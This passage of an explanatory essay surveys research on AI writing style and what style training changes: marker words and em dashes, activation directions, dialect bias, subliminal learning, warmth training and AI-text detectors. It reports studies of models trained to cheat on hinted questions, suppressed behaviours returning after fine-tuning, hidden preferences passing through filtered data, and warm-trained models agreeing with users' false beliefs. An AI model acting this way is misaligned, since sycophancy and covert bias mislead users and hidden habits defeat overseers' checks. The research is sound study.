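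If publicity drove the decline, the best-known words should have fallen most. Of the six words in the MDPI counts that the two widely cited papers had highlighted, "commendable", "meticulous", "intricate" and "showcasing" fell from 2024 to 2025, "pivotal" barely moved and "innovative" rose. Three words from Geng and Trotta's less noticed paper, "crucial", "comprehensive" and "enhance", all rose. These changes mostly fit the publicity explanation, but use of "underscore" nearly doubled, even though it was on Kobak and colleagues' list in 2024 and is one of the Reuters Institute's hallmarks of ChatGPT. The words that fell also tend to be rarer, so they look odder on the page. Authors might delete them for that reason without having read anything about AI vocabulary, and developers might likewise train them away.

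The deeper difficulty is that a published count combines several things that nobody has measured separately. Roughly, the extra share of articles containing "delve" is

share written with AI × how often the model uses the word × how often authors leave it in

If people would have used "delve" in 0.5% of articles anyway, as in 2022, the extra share was 4.4% in 2024 and 1.6% in 2025. The inputs below are invented, but each 2025 row gives the right total:

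| Scenario | Written with AI | Model uses "delve" | Authors keep it | Extra share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 11% | 100% | 4.4% |
| 2025, model changed | 40% | 4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| 2025, authors edit | 40% | 11% | 36% | 1.6% |
| 2025, both, with more AI use | 80% | 4% | 50% | 1.6% |

In the second row the model's tendency has changed, while in the third it is unchanged and people are hiding it. The last row has twice as much AI writing as the first but less than half as many extra "delves". More articles wouldn't show which row is correct, because every article has already passed through all three steps. Even the 0.5% may have changed, since some people now avoid "delve" in their own writing, while others, as Thelwall and Kousha point out, may have learned words like "underscore" from AI.

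The model's word choices are also hard to separate from the author's. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini revise abstracts with an instruction not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", and the words became rarer but did not disappear. An author who adds such an instruction to a prompt is editing the model's output before there is a draft to correct.

Testing the models directly would give better evidence. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared older papers with AI paraphrases of them. Because the topic stays constant, any difference in vocabulary comes from the AI. The comparison showed that part of the recent change in scientific vocabulary was due to style rather than new subjects. Researchers could repeat it with models released at different times. If the 2025 models put "delve" into old abstracts as often as the 2024 ones, authors must be taking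 it out. If they use it less often, the models account for at least part of the word's decline.

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, give another reason not to assume that AI use is falling when a style marker becomes less common. In computer science abstracts, they found many more style words that rose and then fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any of the eight earlier three-year windows they examined. They also built a mathematical model of a writer who wants good text but is penalized if a detector or a suspicious reader flags it. The writer chooses how much of the work to give to AI and how much to clean up afterwards.

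In this model, introducing a detector never increases the use of the marker it looks for, but it can increase the use of AI. An author may have been writing part of the text by hand because AI text is full of words like "delve". Once the threat of detection makes it worthwhile to remove those words, the author has less reason to avoid AI and may use it for more of the writing. The proof shows only that this can happen under certain assumptions about costs. Jagadeesan and colleagues say that their word counts can't establish what caused the rise and fall of these words, and that newer models may simply use them less.

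### A habit that fell without an instruction

Freeburg measured em dash use directly in successive models. In short essays on everyday topics, GPT-4.1 used more than ten em dashes per 1,000 words, and GPT-5.4 used about one. Freeburg ran both models through the API with no system prompt and, in this condition, no style rule, and no one edited the essays. By the definition used here, the drop is a change in tendency, at least for essays of this kind.

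Em dash use rose before it fell. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, used about four. GPT-5.4 had also stopped using headings, bullet points and bold text in its unrestricted essays, where GPT-4.1 had used about six such features per 1,000 words. Training against the em dash alone probably wouldn't have caused that, so it seems more likely that OpenAI changed how the model lays out an answer or trained against several habits at once. Freeburg infers that the company had identified the problem and tuned the model to remove it, but has no direct evidence of what OpenAI did, and didn't count what replaced the dashes.

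In published text, by contrast, em dashes have so far become more common. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a rise in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports one in congressional press releases from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't contradict Freeburg's result, because people were using many models, including some that still used em dashes heavily.

How often a model uses the em dash is also a poor guide to its other habits. GPT-5.4 used almost no em dashes in its essays, but it was also the model in which OpenAI noticed the big jump in mentions of goblins.

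## Measurements inside the model: where the recognisable style sits

OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-5.4, so outsiders can't look inside it to find out what happened to its em dash habit. They can look inside open models, whose weights anyone can download. For many open models, the developers have also released the base version, so researchers can compare the model before and after post-training.

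### A model's activity as a point in space

For each token, a layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. This list is a vector, and it marks a point in a space, just as two numbers can mark a point on a map and three can mark a point in a room. Nobody can picture a space with thousands of dimensions, but distances and angles work the same way there.

A direction in this space is a particular combination of the numbers rising or falling together. A common way to find one is to subtract one average vector from another. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, and the average was (2, 1, 0) while a base model was writing and (2, 4, 4) while its post-trained version was writing. The difference is (0, 3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each number in a vector by the matching number in the direction,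 then adding the results, gives how far the vector lies along that direction. The result is 0.6 for the base model's average and 5.6 for the post-trained model's.

Those scores show only that the direction is correlated with post-training. To test whether it affects the writing, researchers remove it by adjusting the model's activity so that the score is always zero. If the style then fades, the direction was helping to produce it. But the base model's usual score isn't zero either, so removing the direction doesn't turn the assistant back into its base model.

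### The same openings, continued by two kinds of model

Anand and colleagues compared text from post-trained and base models. Pangram detected 98.5% of the post-trained models' text and 9.2% of the base models' text, while GPTZero detected 84.5% and 2.9%. The models continued openings from news articles, scientific abstracts, student essays, opinion pieces and short stories. The researchers had filtered out incoherent base-model text, so the base models didn't escape detection simply by writing nonsense.

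In the news articles, 55% of the human-written words were in runs of ten or more words that also appeared in the researchers' collection of pre-2023 text. The share was 25% for base models and 12% for post-trained ones. The human figure is high partly because the collection overlaps with the sources of the test articles, so the gap between base and post-trained models is more informative.

Some of that gap comes from prompt format, because the base models received raw text to continue while the post-trained models received a request in chat format. When Anand and colleagues gave three post-trained models the raw text instead, detectors still flagged their output 31 to 90 percentage points more often than the base models' output.

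An experiment in *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) suggests how much the chat template alone can affect a model's answers. The template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Maczan asked eight small post-trained models about themselves, with and without the template. With it, 53% of their answers contained disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Without it, 36% did, compared with 12% for the base models. Post-training therefore accounted for 24 points of the 41-point difference and the template for the other 17.

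The template mattered even more inside the models. Without it, a post-trained model's average activity was only 38% of the way from the base model's activity to its own activity with the template. All these prompts were about the model itself, so the split might be different for essays. But the result shows that changing the context can move a model's internal state a long way without changing the weights. An instruction to write plainly might do this too. If so, it would affect more than the words it lists while it was in force.

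### What happened when researchers removed the direction

In seven of the 11 post-trained models, removing the direction lowered the share of text that Pangram flagged by 73 to 98 percentage points. For Gemma-2-9B, the share fell from 100% to 2%. The rewritten continuations mostly stayed on topic but were often more direct, with less visible structure and fewer polished rhetorical phrases. Anand and colleagues hadn't given the models a list of things to avoid.

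For four models, they also tried removing five random directions, none of which changed Pangram's rate by as much as two points. This shows that not just any interference with the model's activity has the same effect, but it is a fairly easy test to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually carries very little of the activity, so removing it changes little. A harder test would remove a direction that carries as much activity as the original one but is unrelated to post-training, such as the average difference between news and fiction.

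The researchers calculated a candidate direction at each layer and kept the one that most reduced the share of text flagged by the detector Pangram. They then tested it on new prompts and with other detectors. Two of those, ImBD and RAIDAR, gave lower scores for all 11 models, so the effect isn't limited to Pangram. For Llama-3.1-8B, Pangram flagged 30% of the text when the direction had been selected using Pangram, but 79% when it had been selected using any of three other detectors. Detectors seem to respond to partly different features of the style, and those features aren't all in the same place in the model.

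Pangram's rate fell by only about six points for OLMo-3-7B and for Tulu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the Llama base model. Tulu 3's developers released a version after each stage of post-training, so the effect can be measured at each stage. After the first stage, which used example answers, removing the direction cut Pangram's rate by 51 points for essays and 56 for stories. After the second, which used preferred and rejected answers, removing it made no difference for essays or stories but still had some effect on news articles.

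The direction had hardly changed. Anand and colleagues compared the directions in the three Tulu versions and Meta's own Llama assistant by the words each one makes more likely, and found them nearly the same. Yet Pangram still flagged 93% of the final Tulu model's text after the direction was removed. The later training may have given the model other ways to produce the same style.

Removing the direction also made the writing worse. An AI judge scored the altered text about three-quarters of a point lower than the normal text on five-point scales for both fluency and relevance. One of the researchers rated a smaller sample and scored the altered text half a point lower for fluency and no lower for relevance. In one of the worst cases, an essay about traditional Chinese values went from academic prose to phrases like "that's change". Ungrammatical writing is less typical of AI, so detection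 may have fallen partly because the text was damaged.

The direction therefore captures more than style, as expected of an average difference between a model that follows requests and one that only continues documents. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction found in a similar way, by comparing a model's default activity with its activity when it plays other characters. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant's end, while "enigmatic" and "dramatic" lie towards the other. This direction may differ from Anand and colleagues', but it suggests that a model's manner of writing is linked to the character it presents.

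### A style that goes beyond vocabulary

In fiction, the effects of post-training reach well beyond word choice. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave the openings of human stories to four versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the base model and one from each of three stages of post-training. They compared the continuations with the original endings. These are the results for stories from *The New Yorker*:

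| Measure | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of shifts in topic | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral emotion | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variety of style across stories (human authors = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The first row measures whether a story stays on one subject and then jumps to another, or moves on in steps of similar size. The next three show how often a program that labels each sentence's emotion chose each category. The last measures how much the style varies from story to story.

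The base model didn't write like the human authors either. It was melodramatic and its style was inconsistent, so a low detection rate doesn't show that a model's writing resembles a person's. Post-training overcorrected, making the stories more neutral and more alike than the originals. It also nearly erased the difference in style between continuations of *New Yorker* stories and continuations of stories from an amateur website.

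Li and colleagues made these measurements with programs rather than readers, and part of the change after the first stage may come from switching to chat prompts. But three other model families also lost conflict and surprise after post-training. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared base and post-trained models from 11 families, using two sets of stories for each family. In 18 of the 22 comparisons, the post-trained model's next-word predictions were significantly more certain. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model closest to human writing overall was a base version of Llama 3.1.

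A list of banned words covers only a small part of the recognisable style. Deleting "tapestry" from a story doesn't add conflict or make its pacing less even. Fine-tuning against thousands of phrases, as in the Antislop experiments, removes more markers, but those markers are still chosen by their wording. It is unclear how small a part word bans cover, because none of these studies measured activity along a post-training direction before and after a ban.

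### Whether fine-tuning removes a habit or covers it

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly everything during its initial training, and that post-training mostly teaches it which abilities and styles to use. If so, style training may add only another superficial change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tests the hypothesis by estimating the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform a task well. Base models could reach strong performance, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough, because post-training had made abilities the models already had much easier to reach.

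The same may be true of some bad habits. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that lead a Llama model to agree with a user's wrong answer. Seven of the ten important heads it lists in the early layers, and nine of the ten in the later layers, were also on the base model's lists. Post-training had adjusted a mechanism that already existed, so later training against sycophancy could turn it down without removing it.

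How easily a suppressed behaviour returns depends partly on how long the fine-tuning lasted. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their English and French model on English alone, it almost stopped writing French within 100 steps. If they reintroduced French at that point, the model recovered it almost immediately. After 1,000 or more steps of English, relearning French took nearly as long as it did for a model that had never been trained on French.

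Luo and colleagues also tested something closer to a style rule by fine-tuning two code-writing models on Python files that all used the same indentation or the same way of inserting values into text. In some cases, though not all, the unused formats again disappeared from the output before their internal traces faded. In the artificial grammar, a penalty that kept the weights close to their starting values did not change the initial suppression, but it could preserve the old internal patterns. Training that changes a model as little as possible may therefore make an old habit easier to revive.

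Other researchers have trained bad habits into models to see how well different treatments last. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, they taught the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When shown a hint, the model switched to the wrong answer on 70% of the questions it got right without one. Fine-tuning on honest answers cut this to 6%. After another 2,000 examples of cheating, the rate was back up to 36%, and after 6,000 harmless reasoning examples it was 11%.

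The model had followed the hints 26% of the time before anyone taught it to cheat, so this may not be a hidden habit coming back. The first round of training to cheat raised the rate by 44 points and the second raised it by 30, each with 2,000 examples. Unless the training settings were very different, the model didn't relearn the habit any faster than it had first learned it. The smaller rise after harmless training could be a drift back towards the original model's behaviour.

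The researchers also tested a method called PEARL, which starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for finishing honestly. Cheating fell to 2%, then rose to 22% after training on the 2,000 cheating examples, or to 4% after the harmless ones. PEARL did even better against a broader problem, harmful answers caused by training on insecure code. These stayed below 2% after 18,000 more examples of that code, compared with 15% for ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller Qwen model, however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better against the 2,000 cheating examples. A version for style might start the model halfway through "not only X but Y" and reward a plain ending.

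Research on erasing knowledge also shows that the method matters. In one test from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), rephrased questions, jailbreaks and worked examples all failed to bring back what a model had supposedly forgotten, but retraining restored its score to within a point of the original. A prompt that invites a banned marker could likewise fail to reveal a habit that retraining would bring back. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a different method of erasing knowledge. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five erased topics, the model still answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three.

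Deeper changes seem to last longer. In one comparison in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the updates that left a model harder to retrain also moved its internal activity further from its starting point. According to *DETER* (2026), at the largest model size tested, suppressing medical material during initial training took nearly 14 times as much fine-tuning to undo as suppressing it afterwards. Companies usually add style rules at the end of training, which this evidence suggests would make them easier to reverse. But these experiments involved facts rather than habits of style, so they don't show how long a ban on a phrase would last.

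Even a lasting internal change doesn't guarantee a lasting change in behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers altered a model's behaviour by building a direction into its weights, then fine-tuned the model. The old behaviour sometimes came back even though the fine-tuning had reversed less than 1% of the edit, so checking only the edit would have missed its return.

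## Experiments that measure behaviour apart from wording

Word counts and activations are indirect evidence of what a model will do. A more direct test measures something that doesn't depend on wording, such as which defendants a model would convict, which animal it names as its favourite or how many medical questions it gets wrong. If those results shift after a change of style, the change affected more than the model's wording.

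### Judging people by their dialect

Overt bias appears when a prompt names a group, and covert bias appears when the text only hints at one. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for both in 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. One of their datasets had 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", which is translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy".

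When other prompts did name African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated with them most strongly were all positive, including "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, the top adjectives were all negative, including "lazy".

The models' decisions also differed by dialect. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they favoured conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

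To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none in its training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored how favourable each model's associations were, from −2 to 2:

| Associations with | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named in the prompt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The result in the first row improved a lot, and the small change in the second could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback "obscures the racist attitudes on the surface". OpenAI also changed other parts of the training between the two models, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback. Describing a named group and judging a speaker may also be separate tendencies, in which case the training changed only the first. The researchers point out that common feedback datasets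 have no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Either way, a company that tested only prompts mentioning race would have thought it had nearly solved the problem.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar split. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. Some texts differed only in a person's name and others only in dialect. All 19 models rated people with Black names as hireable more often than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. When the difference was dialect, all 19 favoured standard English, by an average of 31 points.

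Törnberg suggests that training has corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find, since anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the scores. The study didn't compare models before and after training, so this explanation is a guess. Even for names, the correction was narrow, since 18 of the 19 models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. The hiring result for dialect rests on only 15 pairs of texts, with dialect features added from a list. Hofmann and colleagues found that using more of these features strengthened the stereotypes, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary writing.

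In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The gap between the two dialects' ratings grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further, whereas naming African Americans had produced more favourable answers in Hofmann and colleagues' tests. This may be because developers train models against bias towards named races and pay less attention to named dialects.

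Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits when a model rated the tweets separately, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to side-by-side ratings, so the bias is hard to remove even when training targets it directly.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) report covert dialect bias in judgements about housing, including bias against Nigerian varieties of English. They warn that audits that examine only generated text tend to miss it. Human feedback may make the problem worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give lower scores to text in African American English.

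### Passing on a preference without mentioning it

Companies often fine-tune new models on text that earlier models wrote, and may first filter out unwanted words, as OpenAI did with words for creatures. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a preference can survive a much stricter filter.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers use a system prompt to tell one model, the teacher, to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the cat prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks cats, as in "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

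Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation, in simplified form, supposes that the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + εΔ. Here Δ is the change that made the teacher prefer cats, and ε is a small number. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about

ε × JΔ

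where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in each weight. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is a multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative because it is a squared length. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's preference or at right angles to it, but never away from it. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different and nothing would guarantee this.

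In the cat experiment, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, not from changed weights. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier research in which such a prompt worked much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learned a vector pointing in a similar direction during fine-tuning.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared starting weights help a great deal but aren't strictly necessary. They trained small Pythia models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase in those cases:

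| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can also depend on the system prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues passed a preference for wolves to a Qwen model by fine-tuning it with its usual system prompt. In the most successful setting, "wolf" appeared in 50.4% of the model's answers about animals with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer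 when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

The experiments also suggest where the signal is. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* attributes most of it to the rare points in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stops the transfer. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data also destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues tested the small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained after they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number.

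A new model may still learn a habit even if every mention of it is deleted from the training data. The risk is greatest when the new model starts from the same weights as the model that wrote the data. If it starts from different weights, lists of numbers pass on little of the habit, but ordinary prose may pass on more. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered text. Having an unrelated model paraphrase the data might remove more of the signal than a word filter would, but it could also add the paraphrasing model's own habits.

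Filtering the text is even less useful when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the training text, and the researchers screened out mentions of the animal. The teacher supplied probabilities for each next token, which could include animal names even where the text had none. When the researchers also removed animal names from the probabilities, transfer fell sharply but didn't stop.

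### Warmer answers and more mistakes

The dialect and number experiments both show tendencies that persist even when a model's wording shows no sign of them. By contrast, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides evidence that training a model to write in a different style can change what it tells people.

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's answers in a warmer tone without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user was sad or believed a wrong answer.

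| Question | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.4 points |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| With the user's wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| With a wrong belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 points |

In the paper's illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. In a summary with the same title as the paper, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) calls warmth a small "cosmetic" change.

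The warm models remained about as capable on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who ran only these tests would have seen little wrong.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The resulting cold models had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals. Of these experiments, this control is the closest to style-policing, because it trains models to avoid effusive language. The training didn't make the models much less accurate, and it may have made one of them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, more accurate.

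An instruction about tone can also affect what a model tells users while it is in force. When the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt, the effects were usually smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. But when users stated a wrong belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B.

One possible weakness is that GPT-4o softened some corrections while rewriting the answers to be friendlier. In that case, the models were trained to agree as well as to sound warm. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would catch frequent changes but could miss occasional ones.

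### Whether warmth was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute the declines more to the training conversations than to their tone. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original answers, and another used warm rewrites.

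Training on the original answers often lowered test scores as much as training on the warm ones. Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, a DeepSeek model lost 14 points with the original answers and only 5 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues think the scores fell because long conversations prepare a model poorly for tests made up of single questions.

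Their results don't rule out that warmth itself also lowers scores, though. On the same knowledge test, the Llama and Qwen models each lost 4 points more with warm answers than with the originals. Shi and colleagues also trained the models on a smaller dataset that matched the tests more closely. When all the answers were warm, scores on a test of honesty under pressure fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models. When the tone depended on the subject, with warmth only for emotional support, the changes ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 20.

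The study also cannot settle whether warmth makes models agree more with users. On its sycophancy test, the models already gave the agreeable answer about 94% to 96% of the time before any fine-tuning, so that rate had little room to rise.

Both groups could be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and their own small Llama lost general knowledge after warmth training. Fine-tuning on old conversations may harm small models whatever the tone, while warmth may do further harm that is easier to see in larger ones. The effect of warmth probably also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable characters played by 13 open models. Agreeable characters were much more sycophantic in some models, but the difference was smaller in others and sometimes reversed.

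### Old names for birds

Changing only a model's vocabulary can also have wide effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

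Training the model on a few old bird names also changed its answers about technology, which is surprising if word choice is superficial. The names were a much narrower target than most lists of AI phrases, and a filter for them would not catch the change in those answers.

### Why some changes spread

The breadth of the training might explain part of the difference between these results. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the tone of answers on every subject. Training a model not to disparage Black people affects mainly conversations that mention them, so it could easily leave the model's judgements of dialect unchanged. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because training on bird names was very narrow and still had wide effects, while cold training was as broad as warm training and did little harm.

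A better explanation may be that a model treats style as evidence of who is speaking. A base model learns to predict text by many kinds of writers, and a writer's word choice helps it predict what comes next. Somebody who uses nineteenth-century bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century and thinks of the telegraph as new. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar argument about warmth. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so training a model on warm text could also make it avoid contradicting users. Blunt writers have less reason to avoid contradiction, which would fit the results for the cold models.

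The dialect results fit this explanation too. Hofmann and colleagues note that many white Americans express positive attitudes towards Black people in surveys but act in ways that perpetuate inequality. Polite statements about race are therefore weak evidence of how a writer would judge someone's dialect. A model could learn to make those statements without changing how it judges dialect.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models to make 120 versions. They trained each version to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or praising users' solutions, under one of 15 system prompts. They treat a model's internal state with no added prompt as its default character, and before training they measured how far each prompt moved the model from that state.

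Habits learned close to the model's default character spread more widely to other prompts. The further the training prompt was from that character, the more the habit stayed with that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). A habit of mentioning goblins spread widely when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but largely stayed with the training prompt when it was learned under some other prompts. This supports the idea that the character a model is playing when it learns a habit matters. It doesn't show that learning one habit brings others with it, because the researchers measured only how far the trained habit itself spread.

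A smaller test in the same paper shows that a default can persist despite an instruction. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then added a system prompt telling it to refuse them. The model still accepted 26% of them, although it had accepted none before the training.

The choice of which layers to train may also matter. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), unsafe characters spread further beyond their training data when fine-tuning changed early layers than when it changed later ones. Paech and colleagues trained only the last five layers of Gemma to remove overused phrases. If style training follows the same pattern, their method should have little effect on the model's other behaviour.

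If style identifies a speaker, training a model to avoid a word like "delve" should have little effect on its flattery or accuracy. Most people rarely use the word, so its absence is very weak evidence about who is writing. Training the model to write in a plain, blunt register might do more, because that register is typical of people who are willing to disagree.

None of these studies tested that prediction, but researchers could adapt Ibrahim and colleagues' design to do so. They could rewrite the same 1,617 conversations twice, once replacing only the words on a style list and once using a consistently plain register. They would then fine-tune one copy of the model on each version and a third on the original answers, and count how often each copy agreed with users' false beliefs. If only the plain-register copy agreed less often than the one trained on the original answers, that would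 suggest that the register had changed the model's behaviour and the word list hadn't.

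## Detector evaluations: whether AI text stays recognisable after cosmetic editing

A detector can show whether a text still differs from human writing after someone has removed the best-known signs of AI. If it does, the editing left some regularity in place, although that may be as harmless as a high rate of certain conjunctions. A detector can't show whether the model still flatters its users or invents sources.

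Low scores, such as Pangram's for base models and for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on one author's books, are harder to interpret. The text may still contain patterns that Pangram misses and another detector would find.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model, record the probability p that the model gave each token, and summarise the result as perplexity:

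perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A passage's perplexity is 4 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.25, and 20 if it gave every token 0.05. Chatbots favour likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. The detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars adjust for passages that are hard to predict no matter who writes them.

Other detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five small language models on human and AI answers to the same questions. All five separated the two almost perfectly when tested on answers from the collection they had learned from, but one fell close to chance on a different collection. A simpler classifier with about 60 measurable features did as well as the best of the five. Its most useful features were how often stock AI phrases appeared and how much predictability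 varied from sentence to sentence.

The third approach is to ask a general chatbot whether AI wrote the text. It needs no training data, but in Baidya and colleagues' tests it was much less accurate than the trained classifiers were on familiar material.

All of these can be compared using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A detector that orders every pair correctly has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means that human texts tend to get the higher "AI" scores.

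A detector with a good AUROC can still produce many false positives, which are human texts that it labels as AI. Their number depends on where the user sets the threshold, and their share of all flagged texts also depends on how common AI text is. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the human ones. It flags 90 AI essays and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged essays are human.

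Test collections can also make detection look easier than it is. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) reports that, in three collections of scientific text, the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes were enough to separate human from AI text with an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.997. Some of these differences come from how researchers collected and stored the texts, so a detector that relies on them may have learned nothing about how AI writes.

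Detectors can also go out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 typical AI words in papers from a large conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of them were more than twice as common as in 2021 and 2022, but by 2026 seven of those 11 had fallen below their 2021–2022 level. A detector built on those words would miss much of the recent AI text. Broader changes that nobody was trying to hide, including a wider vocabulary, did not reverse.

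### Light and heavy rewriting

Baidya and colleagues took 200 AI answers from each of two collections and had a small Qwen model rewrite them twice. The light rewrite varied the sentence length, made the tone less formal and avoided formulaic structure. The heavy rewrite started from the light one and removed AI-like patterns more aggressively, with minor grammatical lapses allowed. These are the AUROCs for the collection on which the five classifiers had trained:

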